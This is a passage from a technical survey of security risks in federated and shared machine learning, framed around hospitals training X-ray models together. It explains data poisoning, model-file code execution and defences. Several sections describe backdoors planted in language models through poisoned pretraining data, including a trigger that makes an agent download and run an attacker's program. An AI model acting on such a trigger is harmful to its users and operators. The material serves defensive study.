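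Zhang and colleagues confirmed on public image classifiers that the attack works better the more a model overfits, meaning it performs much better on its training data than on new data. Returning fewer probabilities did not protect the models. On models with 1,000 classes, attacks using only the three highest probabilities did better than attacks using all of them.

These results concern image classifiers and may not carry over to large language models. Developers often train language models on most of their text only once or a few times, which should leave a weaker trace of any one document. Passages that occur many times in the data are an exception. Testing this is also difficult, because text from after the training period differs in subject and style from the training data, and an attack may detect only that difference. The hospitals' adapter for radiology reports could be more exposed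 than the large model it modifies, because they would probably train it several times on a few thousand reports.

### Inputs that fool a model everyone holds

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong, although a person would see no difference. Small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. For example, a logistic regression might detect pneumonia in X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels, using weights that average 0.01 in absolute value. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the 50,176 changes together lower it by about 5, enough to reduce the probability of pneumonia from 92% to 7%. For a neural network, the attacker finds the right directions from the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels.

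An outsider without the parameters can build a substitute model, fool that, and hope that the same image also fools the target. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, show what this depends on. If the attacker makes a change of length $\varepsilon$, the target's error rises by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, S\, \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert$$

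where $\nabla_x L$ is the target's gradient and $S$ measures how closely the substitute's gradient points in the same direction. With $S=0.3$, the attacker gets 30% of the possible effect.

In federated learning, a participant holds the same model that the others use, so it needs no substitute and $S$ is 1. Suppose several banks train a fraud detector together. A dishonest employee at one bank could adjust a fraudulent transaction until that bank's copy accepts it, then send it through another bank. The other banks would see no suspicious queries, because the employee does all the testing offline. Robust aggregation would not help, since the employee's bank may have sent honest updates in every round.

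Separate personal models, such as those Li and colleagues proposed in *Ditto*, would bring $S$ below 1. But *Ditto* keeps each personal model fairly close to the global one, so the global model would probably still be a good substitute. The participants could also defend the model with adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with correct labels to their training data.

Andreina and colleagues tested a more radical alternative, in which participants never merge their parameters. Each participant trains a separate model on its own share of the data and chooses its own training settings, such as the learning rate. To classify an image, the system averages the models' predictions. They compared this with an ordinary ensemble, in which every model trained on all the data with standard settings. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack is the average over three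 strong transfer attacks.

| Number of models | Ensemble, no attack | Ensemble, attacked | Separately tuned, no attack | Separately tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88 | 31 | 87 | 60 |
| 5 | 94 | 35 | 84 | 70 |
| 7 | 94 | 37 | 81 | 74 |

Andreina and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to tuning the models separately, which they associate with a gain of 34.5 percentage points. Using different architectures made no significant difference. However, the separately tuned models were also trained on separate data, while the ensemble's models were all trained on the same data, so the comparison cannot distinguish the effect of tuning from that of data. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, tuning had no significant effect, perhaps because the ensembles already withstood about 95% of the attacks.

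The attacker in this study was an outsider. A participant would hold one of the voting models and could fool it reliably, but fooling the others would depend on transfer. Attacking the vote this way should be harder than attacking a shared global model, though the study did not test it.

### Sharing predictions instead of parameters

Participants who keep separate models can still learn from one another by exchanging predictions. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, in *Cronus*, presented a method of this kind at a workshop in 2021. It is distillation by agreement:

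1. Each client trains a model on its own data.
2. All clients apply their models to the same public, unlabelled dataset and send the server their predictions.
3. The server combines the predictions for each example with a robust rule and returns the result.
4. Each client continues training on its own data together with the public examples, using the combined predictions as labels. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

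If the hospitals used 2,000 public X-rays, each would send 2,000 probabilities per round instead of about 11 million parameters. Chang and colleagues argue that this makes manipulation easier to filter out. The error bounds for rules such as the median and Krum grow with the number of values in an update, so small shifts in millions of parameters can add up. A stronger rule, RobustFilter, avoids this growth, but its computation increases with the cube of the number of values. That cube is 1,000 for ten class probabilities and more than $10^{21}$ for 11 million parameters. Honest participants' predictions also tend to be more similar than their parameters, which makes manipulation harder to disguise.

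The next table compares Cronus with plain averaging of parameters, again in percent. The last two columns show accuracy under the most damaging attack tested. The attack on averaging used a single malicious client, while the attack on Cronus used almost half the clients.

| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Cronus, no attack | Points given up | Averaging, worst attack | Cronus, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
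| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.7 | 95.2 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 93.7 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 93.3 | 89.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 88.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9 | 91.1 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 88.4 | 80.1 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 78.0 |

Without an attack, Cronus was therefore 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging. It was still more accurate than clients training alone, which reached only 76.3% on Purchase and 66.8% on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging is a weak baseline, though. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan reached 89.0% without an attack and 75.6% under the attack that hurt it most, so it was far more accurate than Cronus without an attack and only slightly less accurate under one. However, Bulyan was tested with 20% malicious clients instead of 48%, because its guarantee does not cover a larger share.

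The gain in privacy was clearer. On the Purchase data, a server that used a client's updates to infer whether a record was in the client's training data was right 78.1% of the time when the updates were parameters and 51.7% when they were predictions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The server could still train an imitation of each hospital's model on that model's predictions, but it would have only the predictions for the public images, because it cannot choose its own queries unless it also controls that dataset.

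The choice of public images also limits what the participants can learn. If no image shows the specialist centre's rare disease, the centre cannot pass on what it knows about that disease. If some do, a robust rule may discard the centre's correct predictions, just as it could discard the centre's updates.

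## Attacks through shared training data

Hospitals that exchange predictions on public X-rays have to trust whoever collected those X-rays. Corrupted training data can reach a shared model in three ways, which differ in what the victims can inspect.

An intruder at the clinic could change the clinic's images or labels and then let the training program run normally. The other hospitals never see those images. The server can examine the resulting update, but if it uses secure aggregation, it can examine only the sum of all updates. Everyone can test the global model.

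Suppose instead that the four hospitals had permission to pool their 20,000 images in one database. They could then open any image, ask a second radiologist to check its label, and trace it to the hospital that supplied it. Checking a sample is effective only against large attacks. If 250 images are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 20 are poisoned, the chance is 18%. Even when the sample includes a poisoned image, the radiologist still has to recognise the problem.

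Developers of large language models collect text from web pages that strangers wrote. They can read any given page, but they collect far too many to read them all, and they rarely know who wrote a page or why. Many developers use the same collections, such as the public web archive Common Crawl, so a single poisoned page can affect several models. If the hospitals adapt one of these models to write radiology reports, they probably cannot inspect its original training text.

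### False labels, correct labels and triggers

The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the images' labels but not the images. If the clinic flipped all 1,000 of its labels, 5% of the pooled labels would be wrong. For most kinds of X-ray, the correct labels would still far outnumber the false ones, so the damage might be small. But if 200 of the clinic's images were the only X-rays of children in the pool, flipping just those 200 labels would teach the model the wrong answer for children. Accidental labelling errors can do similar harm, but an attacker can choose where to concentrate the false labels.

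A second radiologist would not catch a poisoned image whose label is correct. A neural network converts each image into a list of internal numbers and bases its answer on those. An attacker could slightly alter the pixels of an X-ray of healthy lungs so that it still looks healthy, but its internal numbers resemble those of one particular patient with pneumonia. The radiologist correctly labels it "no pneumonia". A model trained on this image learns to treat such numbers as a sign of health, and may then miss that patient's pneumonia. The attacker has to predict the internal numbers, which is easiest when everyone starts from the same published network and trains only the last layer.

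Trigger-based poisoning creates a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the answer the attacker wants. These examples can be correctly labeled. If a small mark appears only on X-rays of healthy patients, the model may learn to associate the mark with "healthy" and misclassify an ill patient whose X-ray has the mark. When the training data is unlabeled text, the attacker writes documents in which the trigger is followed by the desired output.

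### When poisoned data are as powerful as false updates

Data poisoning is no more powerful than sending arbitrary updates, since a client could send the same update without the poisoned data. But *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that poisoning is easier to carry out and harder to detect. Even a client that had poisoned its data could hand over its entire dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly.

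Under certain conditions, data poisoning is also just as powerful. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, where, as in *Ditto*, each client $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$ alongside the global model $\rho$. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

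where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the error on the client's data $\mathcal{D}_n$, and $\lambda$ has the same role as in *Ditto*. If an attacker can steer $\rho$ to a chosen target by sending false updates, it can also get as close as it likes to that target by choosing its data and then training honestly. The proof requires that:

- every client's error function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum;
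- the server uses a constant step size;
- the attacker's false updates settle down to a fixed value;
- any client with enough data obtains a personal model that fits those data, whatever the other clients do.

Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that linear and logistic regression can meet the last condition.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$. Four honest clients have personal values of 1 for $\theta$, and a fifth client wants the global value to be −1. Here the global value is the mean of the personal values, so the attacker needs a personal value of −9. To get it, the attacker can create many records with an input of 1 and an answer of −9. Normal training then brings its personal value close to −9, and the global value close to −1.

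In an experiment on handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Ten honest clients had 6,000 images each, and the attacker needed only 2,000 poisoned ones. It started with random images, moved them close to the boundary between two digits, and labelled them to suit its purpose. A person would probably notice that the results did not look like digits, so a quick look at a pooled dataset might expose the attack, but in federated learning nobody except the attacker would see them.

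The proof does not cover deep neural networks in general. Swapping two neurons changes a network's list of parameters but not its outputs, so no unique set of parameters fits a client's data. The theory essentially applies if the clients train only the last layer and the attacker can craft inputs that produce any internal activations it needs.

### Errors on new patients

Generalisation error is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that arbitrary updates can increase this error more than poisoned data can. They note that the 2022 equivalence concerned training without a robust aggregation rule. Their analysis uses one called SMEA, which assumes that $f$ of the $n$ clients misbehave and averages the $n-f$ updates that agree most closely.

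The analysis measures how much the model's loss on any example can change when someone replaces a single honest training record. Generalisation error cannot exceed this sensitivity. For convex error functions, misbehaving clients increase the worst-case sensitivity in proportion to

$$\frac{f}{n-f} \;\text{ for poisoned data,} \qquad \text{and at least } \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} \;\text{ for arbitrary updates,}$$

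apart from constant factors. The second expression holds when at least a third of the clients misbehave. With 15 clients, five of them malicious, the values are 0.5 and 1. With seven malicious clients, they are 0.88 and 2.65.

The gap arises because a client that sends arbitrary updates can react to what the others send. In the proof, half the honest clients pull a parameter up and the other half pull it down. The attackers send values close enough to one half that SMEA discards the other half, and the parameter drifts in one direction. If someone replaces one of an honest client's records, the attackers notice the slight change in that client's updates and switch to extremely large values. SMEA then discards the attackers instead, the honest clients cancel each other out, and the parameter hardly moves. A client that poisons its data must choose that data before training starts, so it cannot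 react to the others' updates, and the error function limits how large its own updates can be.

This is a worst case with artificial data. In a simulation of the same construction with 15 clients, arbitrary updates caused more generalisation error even when fewer than a third of the clients misbehaved, but Boudou and colleagues could not prove that the gap in that range is more than a constant factor. One intruder among the four hospitals would be a quarter of the clients, which is within this unproven range. The result is compatible with the equivalence because Farhadkhani and colleagues studied where an attacker can move the global model, while Boudou and colleagues studied how much the model's performance on new data can suffer.

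### Choosing a defence

Boudou and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Each hospital would commit to its dataset before training and then prove that it had computed every update from that data. An intruder could no longer send arbitrary updates, but could still poison the data before the hospital committed to it.

The proofs can also show that the data lie within a permitted range. In the one-parameter example, a range of −2 to 2 would exclude the answer −9. But the attacker could use inputs of 0.1 with answers of −0.9, which also fit a personal value of −9. Each of these records has less influence on training, so the attacker would need about 100 times as many, and limiting the number of records would also help.

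The hospitals would therefore still need a robust rule to limit the effect of poisoned data. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a similar limit by replacing the squared distance in their formula with an ordinary distance, which caps each client's influence on the global model. In the digit experiment, an attacker who sent false updates took control of the model under the squared distance but failed under the ordinary one. If the intruder can change only the clinic's labels, proofs of correct computation add nothing, and having a second radiologist at the clinic re-read some of the images would be more useful. With pooled data, the hospitals could run the training themselves and put the effort into checking records.

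### Web datasets that change after they are listed

Many image datasets are too large to distribute as files, or contain pictures that the maintainers have no right to copy. The maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could change the pictures after the list was published. Some of the domain names on the list expire, and whoever buys one can put new pictures at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

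The attacker can't edit the captions, but can look for a suitable caption and replace its picture with a misleading one. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of the dataset by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The trained model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. They searched for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

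One proposed remedy is for maintainers to record a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. Maintainers of six datasets adopted this. The four hospitals could use hashes the same way to make sure they all train on the same public X-rays.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. Hash checks also can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded its hash.

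Wikipedia had a related weakness because it copied articles in a predictable order when making its regular downloadable snapshots. An attacker could estimate when it would copy an article, usually to within about half an hour, and make a malicious edit shortly before. The snapshot would keep the edit even if editors soon reversed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would probably reduce that share. Hashes would not help, because the snapshot already contains the bad edit. Wikipedia could instead copy articles in random order, or hold back each snapshot until editors had reviewed recent changes.

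### The 250-document study

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a model's training text. Since larger models train on more text, the attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach that percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number would be enough. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

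The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

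The attack succeeded at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, or on average fewer than two tokens in every million.

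Fine-tuning gave similar results. Fine-tuning is closer to the case of pooled data, because developers often get the examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the results. Under that formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a 50% success rate only from about 17 to about 20. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

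The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers now train much larger models on far more text, so the study does not show that 250 documents can poison a model of any size. The abstract's description of the required number as near-constant "regardless of dataset size" goes beyond the range tested. The number 250 also applies to one simple behaviour, and a more complex one might require more documents.

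It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this for the gibberish attack, but they did test a 6.9-billion-parameter model that they had poisoned to switch from English to German. Further training on German questions with English answers reduced the attack's success almost to zero. However, this training directly opposed the poisoned behaviour, so a developer who did not know about the backdoor might find it harder to remove.

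### From a web page to a finished assistant

The attacker also has to get the 250 documents into the training text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would end up there, using copies of pages rather than live sites. In a sample of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the quality filters then kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page that has comments, so moderation could make the attack much harder.

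Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the type of poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison, the kind used in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining to a finished assistant. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue computer commands. When the backdoor worked, the agent issued a command to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur in ordinary work without any action by the attacker. The most effective poison stated the link between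 trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as technical notes, rather than imitating conversations with an assistant. Poison written this way is harder to filter out.

The file-path backdoor survived all the later training when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned. The largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

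Hu and colleagues did not replicate the 250-document result, because they set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, they used about 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues. At 0.0005%, they used about 500,000, close to the number in the 250 documents, and the largest model still produced the command in some cases. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also sets poison as a percentage, and its scaling plots show performance on clean text rather than the success of a trigger.

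These studies disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor became more effective as models grew. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over another. After further training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the original effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two groups used different poisons, different later training and mostly different model sizes, any of which could explain the disagreement.

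## Attacks through downloaded model files and weights

If an attacker poisons a language model during pretraining, the four hospitals download the poisoned model file from a model hub, a website where anyone can publish trained models. They then train their adapter on top of it.

The download carries two separate risks, and checking for one does little to detect the other. The file may contain instructions that run on the hospital's computer as soon as someone loads it. These could copy patient records or steal passwords even if nobody asks the model for a diagnosis. Alternatively, the file may be safe to load, but its weights may contain a backdoor that stays inactive until an input contains the trigger.

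### Why loading a file can run code

A model in a computer's memory consists of lists of numbers, but also of layers, settings and the links between them. To share it, one program writes all this to a file and another rebuilds it. Python's standard tool for the job is pickle. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain, a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. To rebuild a layer, the interpreter might:

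1. look up the Python function that the file names;
2. read the inputs for that function from the file, such as the layer's size and weights;
3. call the function with those inputs;
4. store the result as part of the model.

Pickle became popular because this flexibility lets it save almost any Python object. But the interpreter does not check that the named function has anything to do with machine learning. If the file names a function that runs operating-system commands, the interpreter calls it in step 3, before the hospital has used the model on any X-rays.

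Apache Spark is a system that processes data on many computers at once, so a malicious model loaded into it may run on several machines. *Spark ML Model Security*, part of Spark's documentation, describes loading a model as "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code". It describes loading models in scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow and other common tools the same way, and holds users responsible for checking what they load.

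SafeTensors, a format that the model hub Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weights. The file lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function specified in the file. A malicious file can therefore supply bad numbers, but it cannot run a command unless the loader has a bug.

The 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18, however, are useless without code that defines the network's layers. If the hospitals get that code from the same stranger who supplied the weights, running it is as risky as loading a pickle file. ONNX, another format, avoids the need for such code by storing the network as a series of predefined operations, such as matrix multiplication. This gives an attacker far fewer options, but not every model can be expressed this way, and the format is better suited to running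 finished models than to training them further.

### Mechanisms presented as secure

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs. Most dealt only partly with the security risk of loading a model, often by leaving it to the user. Hugging Face was the only hub with documented scanning of uploaded files.

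The researchers then examined the "safe mode" in Keras and Skops, a library for scikit-learn models, which are both presented as secure ways to load complete models. They found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in each, and all six let a malicious file run code of the attacker's choice.

Both tools avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, a plain text format that contains no executable code. But the JSON names the Python components that the loader should build, and the loaders did not check those names strictly enough. In another case, safe mode had no effect on files in an older Keras format, and Keras gave no warning. The developers have fixed all six vulnerabilities, but the fixes protect only people who update. Some Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

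Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told Digregorio and colleagues that a truly safe mode is not really possible in Python because "models are code". The team declined to fix the problem with the older format, but the Keras developers fixed it.

To find out how much users trust these mechanisms, the researchers surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Participants saw short programs that differed only in one security setting, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

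| Setting | Average comfort | Worried that the file could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 83.0% |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 15.1% |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading off | 5.9 | 52.8% |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading on | 7.0 | 24.5% |

Some of the added comfort is justified because safe mode blocks the most direct attack. But only eight of the 53 participants still worried about code execution with safe mode on. The names of the settings may also affect how much people worry. Participants worried much less about PyTorch with weights-only loading off, which uses unrestricted pickle, than about Keras with safe mode off. Thirty-nine participants (73.6%) said hubs that scan files would make them more comfortable. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and direct contact, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

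### How well restricted loaders and scanners work

A restricted loader still reads pickle files but calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since late 2024. Its list covers PyTorch's own functions, so the loader also rejects harmless models that need other functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories (model pages with their files) that offered only pickle, and found that 15.4% contained at least one model the loader would refuse. Some software libraries turn the restriction off to keep their models working, so their users lose its protection.

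PickleBall replaces the single list of allowed functions with one for each library. It analyses a library's source code to find which functions that library's models need, then blocks all others during loading. In a test with 252 benign and 84 malicious models, it loaded 79.8% of the benign ones and blocked all the malicious ones. It added about 2.6% to the running time. PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer benign models on the same test. An attacker could still try to misuse the functions that PickleBall permits, but this is harder than attacking a loader that permits any function.

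PickleBall rejects one benign model in five, and a hospital could need one of those models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scanner unrelated to the personalised training method of the same name, reports that the rejected models included 36 of 51 from YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. The hospital could load the model once on an isolated computer, with no network connection or patient data, and copy the weights into a SafeTensors file. It would then need trustworthy code for the architecture.

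Scanners examine a file without loading it and report anything suspicious. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models (25.1%). If two files in every thousand were malicious, a scanner with that error rate would raise about 250 false alarms for two real ones, and people would soon ignore it. Malicious files can also get past scanners. Hugging Face labelled two of the six exploits by Digregorio and colleagues "Safe".

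The new scanner, DITTO, follows the instructions in a pickle file without carrying out the dangerous ones, and assesses each function by how the file uses it. It detected all 92 malicious models in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 benign ones, which would reduce the 250 false alarms to about seven. The same team built the scanner and the benchmark, so an independent test might give worse results.

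Pickle use may be declining. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first includes older repositories, many of which keep a pickle copy alongside a safer one. Those older files can still be downloaded.

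### How far flagged models spread

Malicious files do turn up on hubs. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. A warning on the hub protects people only if it reaches those who use the model, and Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for models that developers used despite a public warning. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and searched for their names elsewhere:

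| Where the flagged models appeared | Extent |
|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 models (22.1%), at 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from repositories that mention a flagged model |
| Fine-tuned versions | 419 models derived from 136 flagged ones |
| Public demonstration apps on Hugging Face | 1,239 apps |

One flagged text-sentiment classifier appeared in 449 repositories and 82 apps. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to SafeTensors.

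A mention in source code does not prove that anyone ran the model, and the most frequently mentioned model exists only for software tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore analysed how 1,156 non-test Python files used the flagged models. For the frameworks they examined most closely, they found 554 places where a program loaded such a model, and in all but one the program lacked or disabled the relevant protection. In 272 cases, the developer called a function that offered no protection against malicious pickle files. None of the recurring code patterns checked the file's origin or integrity.

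These numbers measure exposure rather than attacks. Scanners raise false alarms, so a flagged model may be harmless, and a developer could have checked the file by hand before writing the code. But the search covered only public code, so it missed private code at companies and hospitals.

### Loading files inside federated learning

Federated learning repeats the risk in every round, because clients load the server's model and the server loads the clients' updates. If the hospitals' software used pickle without restrictions, an intruder at the clinic could send an update that runs code on the contractor's server, and from there might reach all four hospitals. Aggregating the updates with a median or trimmed mean would not help, because the code would run when the server loads the update, before it can compare any numbers.

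*A Study on the Security Risks of Model Sharing in Federated Learning* (Di Gennaro, Zanero and Carminati, 2026) focuses on the start of training, when the server distributes the architecture and initial weights. It concludes that older formats without built-in security remain widespread, and that model hubs increase the danger because they can distribute malicious files on a large scale. An earlier survey, *Federated Computing* (2024), lists pickle as a message format in three of 12 federated learning frameworks and advises against using it when participants do not trust one another.

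Replacing pickle doesn't always prevent code execution. FLARE, NVIDIA's federated learning framework, originally used pickle for its messages, which could let an attacker on the network run code without any special access. CIRCL's *GHSA-6qv6-q77g-7qm6* (2022) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. NVIDIA switched to a more limited format, MessagePack, and the advisory as reproduced in Vulners' *GHSA-6QV6-Q77G-7QM6* refers users to a component called FOBS for the supported data types. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (April 2026) reported that a malicious FOBS message could also lead to code execution, with a severity of 8.8. Version 2.7.2 is not affected.

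Toolkits for large models have had similar flaws. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed that NeMo could run an attacker's code when a user opened a malicious checkpoint (a saved state of a model). NVIDIA has issued an update.

### Backdoors in harmless files

A SafeTensors file can hold a backdoored model as easily as a sound one, since both are only numbers. None of the flagged models whose use Nguyen and colleagues examined in detail had a backdoor warning. This does not show that backdoors are rare, because the database's backdoor category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, and a backdoor in the weights may leave the architecture unchanged.

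The hospitals might hope that fine-tuning on their own clean images would remove a backdoor. A simple model shows why it may not. Suppose the model adds up weighted features of an X-ray, and one feature, $x_m$, is 1 if the image carries a small mark and 0 otherwise. Its weight, $w_m$, is −6. For a patient with pneumonia, the other features give a score of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. With the mark, the score is −3 and the probability falls to 5%. Each training step changes the weight by

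$$\Delta w_m = -\eta\,\delta\,x_m$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the rate at which the error changes with the score. None of the hospitals' images carries the mark, so $x_m$ is always 0 and the weight stays at −6 however long they train. Even if training raises this patient's score from 3 to 4, the mark still lowers the probability from 98% to 12%.

In real networks, a backdoor is rarely so separate from everything else. The parameters that respond to the trigger also process ordinary images, so fine-tuning changes them and may weaken the backdoor. Some training methods also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which may weaken it further. Backdoors planted during joint training or pretraining have faded in some cases and lasted in others. If the hospitals freeze the downloaded model and train only an adapter, the weights that hold the backdoor do not change. The adapter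 might counteract the backdoor, but removing the adapter would restore it.

Developers also merge models that others have fine-tuned from the same base, which combines their skills without further training. A common method adds up the changes each model made to the base weights $w_0$:

$$w = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,(w_i - w_0)$$

With $\lambda_i = 1/n$, this is the plain average. If the hospitals average the backdoored model with one clean model whose weight for the mark is 0, merging halves the mark's weight to −3, and the marked X-ray gets a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. But ordinary images do not carry the mark, so the attacker could have set the weight to −12 without affecting normal accuracy, and the merged weight would have been −6. Averaging ten models would dilute the backdoor further, while a larger $\lambda_i$ for the backdoored model would preserve more of it. Deep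 networks do not combine this simply, so the calculation shows how a backdoor can survive merging but not how often it does.

### What signatures and provenance records prove

A publisher can sign a model file by computing its hash and signing the hash with a private key. A hospital that downloads the file computes the hash of its own copy and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed even a single weight since the publisher signed the file, the check fails.

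The signature check still succeeds if the publisher planted a backdoor before signing, trained on poisoned data, or unknowingly merged in someone else's backdoored model. It also succeeds if a thief signs a file with the publisher's stolen key. A valid signature from an unknown publisher shows only that the file came from someone who holds the signing key.

A provenance record adds the model's history, including its base model, training data and software, and who produced each version. If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, the hospitals can check whether their own model descends from it. But the record is only a claim by whoever wrote it, and a dishonest publisher can leave things out. Proofs of correct computation could support part of the record, but they would not expose poisoned data.

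Even simple checks are uncommon. Hugging Face recommends that developers request a specific version of a model by its hash, because the file behind a model's name can change. Nguyen and colleagues note that specifying a hash is optional, and that developers who load a flagged model get no automatic warning like those for ordinary software packages.

The hospitals could also sign their own updates and keep them, along with the global model from each round. If the model later turned out to have a backdoor, they could trace which hospital had sent the harmful update and return to an earlier version. But stored updates can reveal patients' data, so this would give up some of the privacy that secure aggregation provides.

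## Failures that need no attacker

A valid signature shows that a clinic sent an update, but the update may still be wrong because a radiologist mislabelled some images or a processor made an undetected error. Avent and colleagues describe three kinds of non-malicious failure in federated learning: clients that do not report, faults in the software that prepares the data, and noisy updates. Hardware errors, uneven participation and participants who do less work than they promised can also harm the global model.

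### How ordinary faults reach the global model

A client can lose its connection while it downloads the model, trains or uploads its result. It can also be a straggler, finishing after the server has closed the round. In both cases, federated averaging uses only the results that arrive in time. If the clinic misses a round, the weights of the other three hospitals rise from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, and that round's change to the model reflects none of the clinic's patients.

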